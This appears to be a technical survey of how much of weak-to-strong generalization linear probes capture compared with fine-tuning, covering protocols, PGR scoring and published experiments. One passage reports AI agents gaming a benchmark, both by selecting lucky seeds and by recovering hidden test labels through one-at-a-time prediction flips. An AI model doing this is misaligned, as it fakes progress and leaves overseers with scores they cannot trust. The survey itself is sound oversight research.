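# Linear Probes Trained on Weak Labels: How Much of Weak-to-Strong Generalization a Simple Readout Captures

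## What is compared, and how is the gain scored?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a large pretrained model learns a task from the labels of a smaller, less accurate model and ends up more accurate than those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They studied how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, using the small model as a stand-in for the people.

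In their main experiments, the large model learned by fine-tuning, which adjusts its internal weights. A linear probe uses the same labels with less computation. It is a linear classifier fitted to the numbers that the unchanged large model computes internally for each example. If the probe is also more accurate than the labels it was trained on, then some of the gain was available without changing the large model. Measuring how much is easier to get wrong than it looks.

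### Why a weak model supervises a strong one

Developers train AI assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. This works as long as raters can tell good outputs from bad. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No rater could reliably check whether that code is safe or does what the user asked, so the ratings would contain errors that nobody could locate.

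It's hard to study this directly, because a task that people can't judge is also a task without an answer key. The way around it is an analogy. Take a task with known answers, let a small model play the part of the human raters, and hide the answers from the large model during training. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes the same substitution, and the procedure has barely changed since 2023; *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the same three steps:

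1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels, meaning the correct answers. This is the weak supervisor. Run it on examples outside its training data and keep its predictions. These are the weak labels.
2. Train a large pretrained model, the strong model, on the weak labels.
3. Train a fresh copy of the strong model on true labels. Its accuracy serves as the ceiling, which Burns and colleagues gloss as "everything the strong model knows".

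Burns and colleagues ran this on models from the GPT-4 family, using 22 language datasets (on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment), chess puzzles, and ChatGPT preference data. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used much smaller open models, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one.

In step 2, the strong model is trained to match the weak labels, including the wrong ones, so with unlimited data and a perfect fit it would reproduce the supervisor exactly and gain nothing. The hope is that pretraining has already given the strong model a good internal representation of many tasks, so the weak labels only need to indicate which task is wanted. Alignment researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a model to apply knowledge it already has rather than teaching it something new. A probe is attractive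 because it is a fairly direct way to look for that knowledge before the model is finetuned.

### Probes and fine-tuning

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer and token position it computes a vector of activations, typically a few thousand numbers long. We write $h_\theta(x)$ for the vector that a model with weights $\theta$ computes for input $x$ at one chosen layer and position.

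A probing classifier, in the usage that Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews, is any classifier that someone trains to predict a property from a model's representations. The linear version goes back at least to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who wanted to know what each layer of a network contributes. For a yes/no task it is ordinary logistic regression:

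$$p(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h_\theta(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ is a vector of the same length as the activations and $b$ is a single number. The probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and squashes it into a probability. Fitting it means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[q_i \log p(x_i) + (1-q_i)\log\big(1-p(x_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

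where $q_i$ is the label of example $i$. A hard label is 0 or 1, and a soft label is a probability such as 0.8. The first part is the cross-entropy loss, which grows when the probe puts low probability on what the label favours. The second part penalises large weights, with a strength $\lambda$ that the experimenter picks. Throughout, $\theta$ stays frozen. For any $\lambda$ above zero this loss has a single lowest point, so two people who fit the probe to convergence on the same data get the same classifier.

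Fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss, but over $\theta$ as well. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues replaced the strong model's last layer, which normally turns activations into scores for the next word, with a linear classification head, and then trained all the weights. So the fine-tuned classifier is also a linear readout of activations. If the probe reads the final layer, the only structural difference is that fine-tuning can change the activations.

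Some theoretical work deliberately sets that difference aside. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) uses one formal setup for both fine-tuning and probes on intermediate activations, and treats each model's features as given. This is convenient for proofs, but measuring what fine-tuning gains by changing the features requires an experiment with both methods.

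### The five conditions

Burns and colleagues compared five ways of combining the two methods with the two kinds of label, all on the strong model:

- Weak-label probe: fit a probe to the untouched model's activations, using weak labels.
- True-label probe: the same, using true labels. This estimates how much of the task a linear readout can get out of the untouched model when the labels are perfect.
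- Weak-label fine-tuning: update the model's weights on weak labels.
- True-label fine-tuning: update them on true labels. This is the usual ceiling.
- True-label probe after weak-label fine-tuning: fine-tune on weak labels, freeze the result, and fit a new probe to its activations using true labels.

Someone without the true labels could use only weak-label probing and weak-label fine-tuning. The other conditions are diagnostic. For example, comparing the true-label probe with true-label fine-tuning holds label quality fixed and shows how much the restriction to a linear readout reduces accuracy (about ten points on average in the experiments of Burns and colleagues).

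The condition that combines both methods fits a probe with true labels to a model that has been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning may make the right answers easier to read from the model's activations even if the model still outputs the supervisor's mistakes, so its accuracy alone would not reveal the change. To detect it, a true-label probe is fitted on the same examples before and after fine-tuning. Both probes are trained on true labels, so any difference between them must come from the activations.

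### A fair protocol

The comparison is meaningful only if the probe and the fine-tuned model get the same information, and several decisions that seem routine can give them different information.

Burns and colleagues turned every language dataset into yes/no questions. They converted each multiple-choice question into several question-and-answer pairs, labelled each pair correct or incorrect, and kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect pairs for each question. They also balanced the test sets, so that guessing scores 50% and a classifier can't score higher just by favouring the more common class.

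Then split the data. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, used four parts in its replication with Llama 3 8B as the strong model:

| Part of the data | Labels | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor training set | True | Train the weak supervisor |
| Strong-model training set | Weak | Train the probe and the fine-tuned model |
| Validation set | Weak | Decide when to stop and which settings to use |
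| Test set | True | Score everything |

The supervisor must label examples it did not train on. It may have memorised the answers to its own training examples, which would make the weak labels more accurate than its test accuracy suggests, and part of the apparent gain would then come from those memorised answers. The same problem can arise less visibly when two examples share a question or a passage, so Burns and colleagues always put related examples in the same half of the data. For the true-label conditions, the cleanest choice is to keep the strong model's training examples and replace the weak labels with the correct ones, so that only the labels change.

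Whether the weak labels are soft or hard also matters. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language tasks and found them typically well calibrated, meaning that a label of 0.6 was right roughly 60% of the time. A soft label of 0.6 pulls a classifier only slightly toward "yes", but if it is converted to a hard "yes", it pulls as strongly as a label the supervisor was sure of. Either form is defensible as long as both methods get the same one.

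A probe also needs a token and a layer to read from. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's activations can depend on the whole input, so the last token is the natural position. Researchers agree less on the layer. Burns and colleagues read the final one, while EleutherAI used layer 16 of 32 and found that middle layers did a little better than early or late ones. Alain and Bengio had earlier found that classes become steadily easier to separate linearly with depth, but they attributed this to the linear classifier at the end of the networks they studied. A pretrained language model's last layer serves next-word prediction, so there is no strong reason to expect its final activations to be the best ones for reading a moral judgement, for example.

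Trying every layer and reporting the best test score tends to overstate how well a probe performs. With 32 layers and a handful of penalty strengths, there are well over a hundred probes, and the best score is partly due to luck. An experimenter can instead fix the layer in advance, or pick the one whose probe agrees best with the weak labels on the validation set. The second method is legitimate but not neutral, since agreement may also be highest at the layer from which the supervisor's errors are easiest to predict. With a middle-layer probe, the nesting described above no longer holds, because the probe differs from the fine-tuned model in which layer it reads as well as in whether the weights changed.

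Regularisation, which keeps a classifier from fitting its training labels too closely, probably matters more for probes than their simplicity suggests. If there are fewer training examples than numbers in the activation vector, a linear classifier can usually reproduce every training label, including the wrong ones. The penalty $\lambda$ or early stopping prevents this. EleutherAI used a penalty of 0.01. Burns and colleagues used no penalty in their main probing experiment, but trained for up to 200 passes over the data with early stopping. In a smaller synthetic experiment, they used the default settings of a standard software package, which include a light penalty. These setups produce different classifiers, so a weak result from one doesn't show that probes in general perform poorly.

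True labels can most easily enter the comparison through early stopping. A strong model trained on weak labels often improves for a while, then gets worse as it starts to fit the supervisor's errors. Anyone with the true labels can stop training at the peak. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, since the setup assumes that nobody has those labels. On the language tasks, they found that it recovered about 10 percentage points more of the gap than stopping on weak labels, and 15 more than training to the end. Both methods should therefore stop on the same criterion, agreement with weak labels on held-out examples.

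Finally, researchers should score on the test set as rarely as possible. Wen and colleagues give an extreme example of the problem with frequent scoring. They let AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the best-scoring model, which in effect turned the test set into a validation set. Agents also recovered hidden test labels by flipping one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Human researchers do a milder version of this whenever they tune against test results. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked true labels many times while developing their methods, so they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of development.

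### Scoring the gain

The standard score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Burns and colleagues define it as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

where "student" is the accuracy of whatever learned from the weak labels. A PGR of 0 means no improvement on the supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the weak labels did as well as true ones.

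The formula leaves open which ceiling to use. With fine-tuning alone there is only one candidate. With probes there are two, and the choice can change the conclusion. The following accuracies are invented for illustration:

| Condition (invented numbers) | Accuracy | Gain over supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 60% | – |
| Weak-label probe | 66% | 6 points |
| True-label probe | 70% | 10 points |
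| Weak-label fine-tuning | 72% | 12 points |
| True-label fine-tuning | 80% | 20 points |

The weak-label probe has a PGR of 6/10, or 60%, measured against the true-label probe. Weak-label fine-tuning also has a PGR of 60% (12/20), measured against true-label fine-tuning. Despite the equal PGRs, the probe gains only half as much as fine-tuning, because its 60% is of a gap half the size. The probe's PGR is 6/20, or 30%, when measured against the fine-tuning ceiling.

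For the question of how much of the fine-tuning gain a probe gets, the most direct number needs no ceiling at all. Call it the captured share:

$$\text{captured share} = \frac{\text{weak-label probe} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{weak-label fine-tuning} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Here it is 6/12, or 50%. It relates to the two own-ceiling scores in a simple way:

$$\text{captured share} = \frac{\text{PGR}_{\text{probe}}}{\text{PGR}_{\text{fine-tuning}}} \times \frac{\text{true-label probe} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{true-label fine-tuning} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

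In the invented example, that is (60%/60%) × (10/20). The first factor compares how well each method copes with bad labels, and the second compares how much each could achieve with perfect ones. The probe loses nothing on the first factor and half on the second, so its whole shortfall comes from the limits of a linear readout. Other accuracies could give the same 50% because the probe copes worse with bad labels, so it's worth computing both factors.

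The captured share is biased if the protocol favors either method. Suppose true labels were used for early stopping with the fine-tuned model but not with the probe, and this raised the fine-tuned model's PGR by ten points. On a 20-point gap, that is two points of accuracy, so fine-tuning would score 74% instead of 72%, and the captured share would fall from 50% to 43% with no change in the probe.

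The captured share is also noisy. On a test set of 1,000 examples, an accuracy of 66% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Shifting the probe's accuracy by that much in either direction moves the captured share to 38% or 63%, although some of this noise cancels when every condition uses the same test examples. The noise grows as the denominator, fine-tuning's gain over the supervisor, shrinks. If that gain is only one point, the captured share can come out at a meaningless minus 100% or plus 300%. PGR has the same weakness. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid where the weak model outperforms the ceiling, and EleutherAI dropped four datasets on which all of its models were nearly perfect.

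Averages over tasks need care for the same reason. Suppose the probe gains 1 point and fine-tuning gains 2 on one invented task, and the probe gains 8 and fine-tuning 10 on another. The average of the two captured shares is 65%, while the share of the total gain is 9/12, or 75%. Both are valid, but the first weights the tasks equally and the second gives more weight to the task where fine-tuning gains more. The underlying accuracies should always accompany either figure. The score also depends on the performance metric. EleutherAI computes PGR from the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones, regardless of its decision threshold. A probe with a good direction $w$ and a badly placed threshold $b$ does well on that measure and poorly on accuracy.

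The ceiling has a deeper problem that better statistics won't fix. Fine-tuning on true labels is supposed to show what the strong model already knows, but training on thousands of correct answers may also teach it new things, in which case the gap in the denominator partly reflects that teaching. The ceiling can also be too low. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) points out that a weak supervisor sometimes knows things that the strong model does not, even after the strong model has trained on true labels. A method that fully used both models' knowledge could therefore exceed the ceiling. The captured share doesn't depend on the ceiling, which is a good argument for reporting it, though it doesn't measure how much either method leaves unrecovered.

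### When the supervisor is itself a probe

Burns and colleagues also ran experiments with only linear probes. They froze both the small and large models. They trained a linear head on a small model with true labels, then used its predictions as weak labels to train a linear head on a large model. The overall pattern resembled the fine-tuning results. They recommend this setting for trying out ideas because the experiments run much faster.

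Comparing the PGR from such an experiment with the PGR from fine-tuning doesn't give the probe's share of the gain, because the two experiments have different supervisors. A small model with a linear head will usually be less accurate than the same model after fine-tuning. It will also make different mistakes, which may be easier or harder for another linear classifier to copy.

To continue the invented example, suppose the small model scores 60% after fine-tuning but only 55% as a probe. A strong-model probe trained on the small-model probe's labels reaches 64%. Its gain is 9 points, and its PGR against the true-label probe is 9/15, again 60%. Dividing those 9 points by fine-tuning's 12 makes the captured share appear to be 75%. The probe in the table captured only half, although it was more accurate, at 66%. The share is higher here only because the gain is measured from 55% instead of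 60%.

The remedy is to train both the probe and the fine-tuned model on the same set of weak labels from one supervisor. The probes-only experiments show that weak-to-strong generalization can occur without changing either model's weights, but we can't tell from them what fraction of the fine-tuning gain this accounts for.

### What the comparison is for

Burns and colleagues suggested that weak supervision works when the task is already "salient" inside the strong model, and proposed linear readability as one possible measure of salience. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) starts from two findings that a theory of the effect has to explain: weak labels can elicit capabilities through a probe on fixed representations, and full fine-tuning does better.

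Accuracy alone can't show whether the extra gain is elicitation. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) defines eliciting as surfacing structure that is already in the model but not readily accessible, and teaching as encoding predictive structure that the model lacked. Both raise accuracy, and both can start from the same score, since a latent ability and an absent one may look identical from outside. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses a behavioural criterion instead: training elicits a capability if it makes more likely what the model could already produce within a realistic budget of samples and search, and creates one if it brings new behaviour within that budget. This criterion suits long answers such as proofs or programs. It is less useful for yes/no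 questions, where a model can always produce either answer and the hard part is producing the right one consistently.

Probes offer a third kind of evidence, about the inside of the model, which doesn't perfectly match either definition. A high captured share suggests that the pretrained activations already separated right answers from wrong ones along some direction, and that noisy labels were enough to find it. However, a probe is itself a trained classifier and may learn the task on its own, as *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes of larger probes. A low captured share is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the knowledge or may have held it in a form that no linear classifier can use until training rearranges it. Awano and Suzuki's mathematical model describes an intermediate case, in which pretraining has narrowed the relevant feature down to a small subspace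 of the input, and training on the weak model's outputs then finds the exact direction within it. They call this elicitation, although the network's features change during the process.

The five conditions can test whether training on weak labels used knowledge already represented in the strong model's activations or changed how the model computes its answer.

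## How much of the gain have probes captured in experiments?

Probes trained on weak labels often become more accurate than their supervisors, and fine-tuning on weak labels usually does better still. The relative size of the two gains is much less clear. Only two published experiments, by Burns and colleagues in 2023 and EleutherAI in 2024, appear to have trained both a probe and a fine-tuned model on the same weak labels for language tasks. Both groups published charts but not the accuracies needed to calculate what share of the fine-tuning gain the probes captured, so any estimate has to rest on arithmetic and on studies that trained only probes.

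### The OpenAI comparison

Burns and colleagues ran all five conditions on a subset of their language tasks. With true labels, average test accuracy was 72% for the probe and 82% for fine-tuning. They concluded that the model's final activations before fine-tuning do not represent the best solution to most of these tasks in a fully linear form.

The chart shows the averages for the weak-label probe and weak-label fine-tuning only as bars, without printed values. According to the text, each scored below its true-label counterpart, which puts the weak-label probe below 72%. Weak-label fine-tuning scored noticeably below 78%, the average for a true-label probe after weak-label fine-tuning. Even exact bar heights would not be enough to calculate the share of the gain that the probe captured, because both gains are measured from the weak supervisor's accuracy, which the chart doesn't show.

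The printed averages do constrain it, though. The captured share equals the ratio of the two PGRs multiplied by the ratio of the two gaps, and for these tasks the ratio of the gaps is

$$\frac{72 - s}{82 - s}$$

where $s$ is the supervisor's accuracy in percent. With a supervisor at 60% the ratio is 12/22, or 55%. At 65% it is 7/17, or 41%, and at 70% it is 2/12, or 17%. The probe would capture exactly this share if it recovered the same fraction of its own gap as fine-tuning did.

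A probe could capture more, because a classifier with a few thousand parameters may fit fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than a model with billions. In the same work, fine-tuning GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. If that held here with a supervisor at 65%, fine-tuning would reach 73.5%, a gain of 8.5 points. A probe that also recovered half of its own gap would gain 3.5 points, or 41% of the fine-tuning gain, rising to 7 points, or 82%, if it did as well with weak labels as with true ones. Around half is therefore a reasonable guess for the probe's share on these tasks, but it depends on an assumed supervisor.

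As the supervisor's accuracy approaches 72%, the probe's possible gain shrinks to zero, while fine-tuning could still gain up to ten points. The captured share therefore depends on the supervisor as well as the strong model. The same model could have a high share under a poor supervisor and a share of zero under a good one.

### Probes trained on labels from other probes

In their probes-only experiments, Burns and colleagues trained every probe using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 examples. They plotted accuracy on each dataset for students and supervisors of many sizes. The generalization was "qualitatively similar" to that of fine-tuning, although fine-tuning gave better results.

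Such experiments are fast because an experimenter can run the large model over the data once, store the activations and then fit hundreds of probes to them. Two of the methods in the work first showed promise with probes:

- The confidence loss mixes each weak label with the strong model's own current prediction, rounded to yes or no. The model can then keep a confident answer that its supervisor contradicts.
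- Bootstrapping puts models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the strong model. Each one learns from the labels of the model below it and produces labels for the model above.

The confidence loss and bootstrapping both later worked with fine-tuning, at least in some settings. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the confidence loss raised the typical PGR from about half to nearly 80%. Bootstrapping gave the best results on chess puzzles. Simpler losses that only push predictions away from 50% also helped probes in early trials, but they generally did worse than the confidence loss with fine-tuning. Methods that failed with probes may never have been seriously tried with fine-tuning, so it's hard to know how often probe results would be a poor guide to fine-tuning.

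*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) cites this similarity as the reason for using only probes in an experiment where Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B on 19 datasets. The experiment varied the proportion of "overlap" examples in the training data. These examples contain both an easy pattern, which the small model can use to label them correctly, and a hard pattern, which only the large model can pick up. The large model's probe can learn the hard pattern from them and apply it to examples that have no easy pattern.

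The probe could be less accurate than its supervisor when there were too few overlap examples or when they were detected unreliably. With a moderate number, it roughly matched the supervisor or did slightly better, and with many, it approached the accuracy of a probe trained on true labels. All three outcomes occurred with the same pair of models, so a single average over datasets does not show these differences.

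Probe-only studies in other settings also find gains. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) trained linear functions on the strong model's fixed representation, using synthetic, molecular and language data. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025), the smallest GPT-2 model supervised three larger ones. On every language dataset, the strong model's test loss was lower than the supervisor's.

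The student in that second result was a weighted mixture of 100 logistic regression heads, so it was more flexible than an ordinary probe. A lower loss also does not guarantee higher accuracy. If a supervisor gives a wrong answer a probability of 99% and the student gives it 60%, the student's loss is much lower, but both are wrong.

None of these experiments fine-tuned a strong model on the same labels, so none of them gives a captured share.

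### An image test without class labels

In experiments on language tasks, the strong model may have already read the answers, a problem Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. Their example is SciQ, a set of simple science questions. Very similar questions, with human-written answers, probably appear in the pretraining data of GPT-4-family models. Training on that text would reward a model for representing which answer is correct. A probe might then beat its supervisor only because pretraining on human-written answers had already made the distinction between right and wrong answers prominent. If future systems learn things that no person has written down, that knowledge may be harder to reach with weak labels.

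Burns and colleagues therefore ran a test on images. Their strong models came from DINO, a method that trains an image network, without class labels, to give matching outputs for different views of the same picture. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled 40,000 photographs from the validation set of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. They trained probes on two frozen DINO models with those labels and tested them on the remaining 10,000 photographs.

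| Strong model | Weak supervisor | Weak-label probe | True-label probe | Gain over supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 points | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 points | 41.5% |

With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so neither gain is likely to be due to chance. ViT-B/8 gained almost twice as many points as ResNet-50, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is 11 points higher. Choosing between them by PGR alone would therefore select ResNet-50, the less accurate classifier.

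The test shows that a probe can outperform its weak supervisor even when the strong model was pretrained without class labels. That makes it harder to attribute all such gains to memorised answers. But the pretraining data still carried some information about the classes, because DINO's images also came from ImageNet, and people had collected those photographs to fit its categories. A network that learns to group similar pictures will find those categories more easily in such a collection than in a random sample of photographs.

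The length of training may also have affected both PGRs, because a classifier usually learns fewer of its supervisor's mistakes when training stops sooner. Burns and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 probe for 20 passes over the data and the ViT-B/8 probe for 5. The bigger gap in the evidence is that nobody fine-tuned either DINO model on AlexNet's labels, so we don't know how much fine-tuning would have added, if anything.

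### The EleutherAI comparison

EleutherAI trained both fine-tuned students and probes. It fine-tuned Qwen1.5 0.5B on true labels, then used it to label the training data for Llama 3 8B. It fine-tuned Llama on these weak labels with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and trains a small correction to them. It also fitted two kinds of probe to the original Llama's activations at layer 16. One was logistic regression. The other was a nearest-neighbour probe, which finds the 50 training examples with the most similar activations and predicts from their weak labels. This second probe is not linear, but it also leaves the strong model unchanged.

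Fine-tuning beat the supervisor on all 21 datasets where the models could differ in performance. The probes did poorly on many of these datasets, though they beat the fine-tuned model on some. On a few, the probes' PGRs were so low that EleutherAI left them off the chart. A PGR far below zero means the probe did worse than the supervisor, but a small gap in the denominator can exaggerate the loss.

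EleutherAI tried to improve the probes by changing their settings, including the layer used, but found no setting that was clearly better. Logistic regression did best with a penalty of around 0.01, "when it works at all". As the number of neighbours rose above 50, the nearest-neighbour probe got steadily worse on most datasets but slowly improved on some.

The penalty results are evidence about why weak supervision works. A larger penalty makes logistic regression rely more on directions along which the activations vary strongly. If the correct answer were among the most prominent of these directions and the supervisor's mistakes were not, a heavy penalty should have filtered out many of the mistakes. But increasing the penalty stopped helping beyond a moderate strength, which suggests that the correct answers to many of these tasks were not that prominent in Llama's middle layer.

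EleutherAI also tried using the probes to clean the data before fine-tuning. In the filtering experiments, it removed the 10% of training examples where a probe disagreed most with the weak label. It tested both probes this way, along with TopoFilter, an existing method that looks for mislabelled examples by comparing each one with its neighbours in activation space. TopoFilter's first step removed more than 10% of the data on seven datasets. In the relabelling experiments, EleutherAI replaced all the weak labels with a probe's predictions and fine-tuned Llama on those. Neither filtering nor relabelling did as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels.

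Filtering only works if most of the examples it removes are the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20% of the training set and the filter removes a tenth of the examples. If every removed example is mislabeled, the remaining labels are 89% accurate. If the removed examples are mislabeled no more often than the rest, accuracy stays at 80% and the strong model has less training data. The poor results suggest that the probes' disagreements were closer to the second case, or that the removed examples were useful despite their labels.

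The relabelling failure is limited evidence against the probes, because a fresh model might not have gained even if the probes had produced better labels than the supervisor. EleutherAI also relabelled the data with the fine-tuned Llama itself, which was more accurate than the original supervisor, and trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement either.

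The setup of the comparison slightly favored fine-tuning. EleutherAI's default loss for the fine-tuned models included a version of the confidence loss, while its description of the probes mentions no such term. The effect was probably small, since the confidence term beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

A more serious limitation is that EleutherAI did not train any probes on true labels. A weak-label probe can fail because the layer doesn't represent the task linearly, or because the probe learns the supervisor's mistakes. Without a true-label probe on the same activations, there is no way to tell which happened.

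### Why the two language comparisons look different

Fine-tuning outperformed probes overall in both comparisons, but the two groups differ on how well a probe can substitute for it. Burns and colleagues found probes reliable enough for trying out ideas, while EleutherAI found that they failed on many datasets.

Part of this discrepancy comes from how each group reported its results. Burns and colleagues' chart averages over tasks, and an average of 72% could include some tasks near 90% and others barely above guessing. EleutherAI showed each dataset separately, so the failures are visible. The description "qualitatively similar" refers to how accuracy changes with the size of the student and the supervisor. Those trends could match even if every probe were ten points less accurate than the corresponding fine-tuned model.

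The source of the labels probably explains more. When Burns and colleagues used probes as both supervisor and student, the supervisor was probably less accurate than a fine-tuned one, which left the student more room to improve. EleutherAI's supervisor was a fine-tuned model, and on some datasets it may have approached or even exceeded the best accuracy that any linear readout of Llama could reach. A probe can't gain much on those datasets, however well it handles bad labels. On datasets where the task is nearly linear in Llama's activations, the probe has plenty of room to improve, and its simplicity may help. This would fit EleutherAI's mix of bad failures and occasional wins, though only probes trained on true labels could confirm it.

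The choice of layer is a poor explanation for the difference between the two results. Burns and colleagues probed the final layer, while EleutherAI probed a middle layer and found late layers slightly worse.

The metric doesn't obviously explain the difference either. EleutherAI used the area under the ROC curve, which should be more favorable to probes than accuracy is. But it may have contributed to the extreme PGRs, because it cannot exceed 1 and good models have similar scores just below that.

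Regularisation also seems unlikely to be the main cause. Burns and colleagues used early stopping and EleutherAI used an explicit penalty, but these have similar effects on a linear classifier, and EleutherAI tried several penalty strengths.

Model size is harder to rule out. Burns and colleagues used models up to GPT-4 and found that their largest students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did. EleutherAI used a single strong model with 8 billion parameters and warned that its negative results might not hold for larger ones. Larger models may represent more tasks linearly, or represent them more prominently, and either would help a probe. The stronger DINO model gained more points in the image test, but this is weak evidence because the test included only two models.

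### Studies from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained both a linear probe and a fully fine-tuned strong model on the same weak labels. Several used one method or the other, and two used both but on different tasks.

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) has three sets of experiments. In the first, 150 small transformers supervised MolBERT, a model of molecules. In the second, 22 text-embedding models supervised a stronger one, NV-Embed-v2. The first two sets trained only a task head on fixed embeddings. In the third, 28 smaller language models supervised Qwen-7B, and training updated all of Qwen's weights. Each set used a different strong model, so the results can't show what fine-tuning would have added to any of the probes.

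In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) also split their experiments between the two methods, using probes to estimate people's ages from face photographs and to classify coloured digits, and full fine-tuning to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With both methods, the strong model tended to recover more of the gap when its features overlapped less with the supervisor's. This supports the view that probes and fine-tuning follow similar trends, but doesn't show that their gains are similar in size.

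Other recent work does no fine-tuning. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) froze its vision models and trained only classification heads. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) fitted probes to every layer of language models at successive stages of pretraining. It trained these probes on the datasets' own true labels, so they can't show how a probe responds to a supervisor's mistakes.

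The closest recent comparison is an image classification study by Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*. They used CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, using one network for images and another for text. The weak supervisors were ordinary image classifiers, and the tasks came from DomainNet, which has 345 object categories in each of six styles, such as sketches and paintings. The study compared linear probes with prompt tuning, which leaves both networks unchanged and learns a few vectors to insert into the text description of each class. Prompt tuning is therefore another way of classifying the same frozen image features, not fine-tuning in the sense used by Burns and colleagues.

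They trained both the probes and the prompt-tuned models with four losses: cross-entropy with hard labels, distillation (which matches the supervisor's full set of probabilities), and two versions of the confidence loss. Neither confidence loss gave the probe a higher average accuracy than distillation did. They also proposed a third kind of student, which stores one vector, or prototype, for each class and picks the class whose vector is closest in direction to the image's features. The table omits the confidence losses and shows averages over the six styles.

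| Student | Accuracy | Difference from supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 58.5% | – |
| Prompt tuning, cross-entropy | 55.4% | −3.1 points |
| Linear probe, cross-entropy | 57.7% | −0.8 points |
| Prompt tuning, distillation | 60.8% | +2.4 points |
| Linear probe, distillation | 61.1% | +2.6 points |
| Class prototypes | 64.7% | +6.3 points |
| Strong model trained on true labels | 66.5% | +8.1 points |

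Changing the loss from cross-entropy to distillation raised the probe's result by 3.4 points, from slightly below its supervisor to clearly above it. This gain is larger than the difference between probes and prompt tuning under either loss. Two studies could therefore reach different conclusions about whether probes beat their supervisors if one used hard labels and the other used soft ones. Label type can't explain the difference between the two language comparisons, since both trained their students on soft labels.

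Like the distilled probe, the prototypes leave the image network frozen, and scoring by direction is close to a linear readout. Yet the prototypes recovered about 78% of the gap to the true-label model, while the probe recovered about 32%, so the probe left much of what was available in the same frozen features unused. The prototypes also draw on knowledge from the text network, because each begins as CLIP's text representation of a phrase like "a photo of a dog". Li and colleagues' table has no row for the prototypes before training, so some of the 6.3 points may have nothing to do with the weak labels. Even so, a poor result from a standard weak-label probe is not good evidence that the knowledge is missing from the activations.

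Li and colleagues also varied the supervisor while keeping the clip-art task and the strong model fixed. The distilled probe gained 14.6 points with a supervisor at 51.3%, but only 2.1 points with one at 69.5%. This fits the arithmetic for the OpenAI comparison, in which the probe's gain shrinks as the supervisor gets closer to the limit of the readout.

The ranking of probes and prompt tuning was less stable. On OfficeHome, a smaller set of pictures of everyday objects, prompt tuning was about two points ahead of probes with every loss function, so the small lead for probes in the table probably shouldn't count as a general result.

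### Correct labels that cover only easy questions

A weak supervisor tends to be right on easy examples and wrong on hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) studied a simpler version of this problem, with labels that were all correct but covered only easy questions. It compared linear probes, QLoRA (a form of LoRA that needs less memory) and in-context learning, which puts the labelled examples in the prompt and involves no training. The main model was Llama 2 70B, and the questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics.

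For the probes, they combined each question with each possible answer, took the activations at the last token and computed a weighted sum. The answer with the highest sum was the prediction. Both the probes and QLoRA had only 160 training questions, because the researchers needed to keep enough hard questions for testing. They scored each method by

$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{unsupervised}}{\text{hard} - \text{unsupervised}}$$

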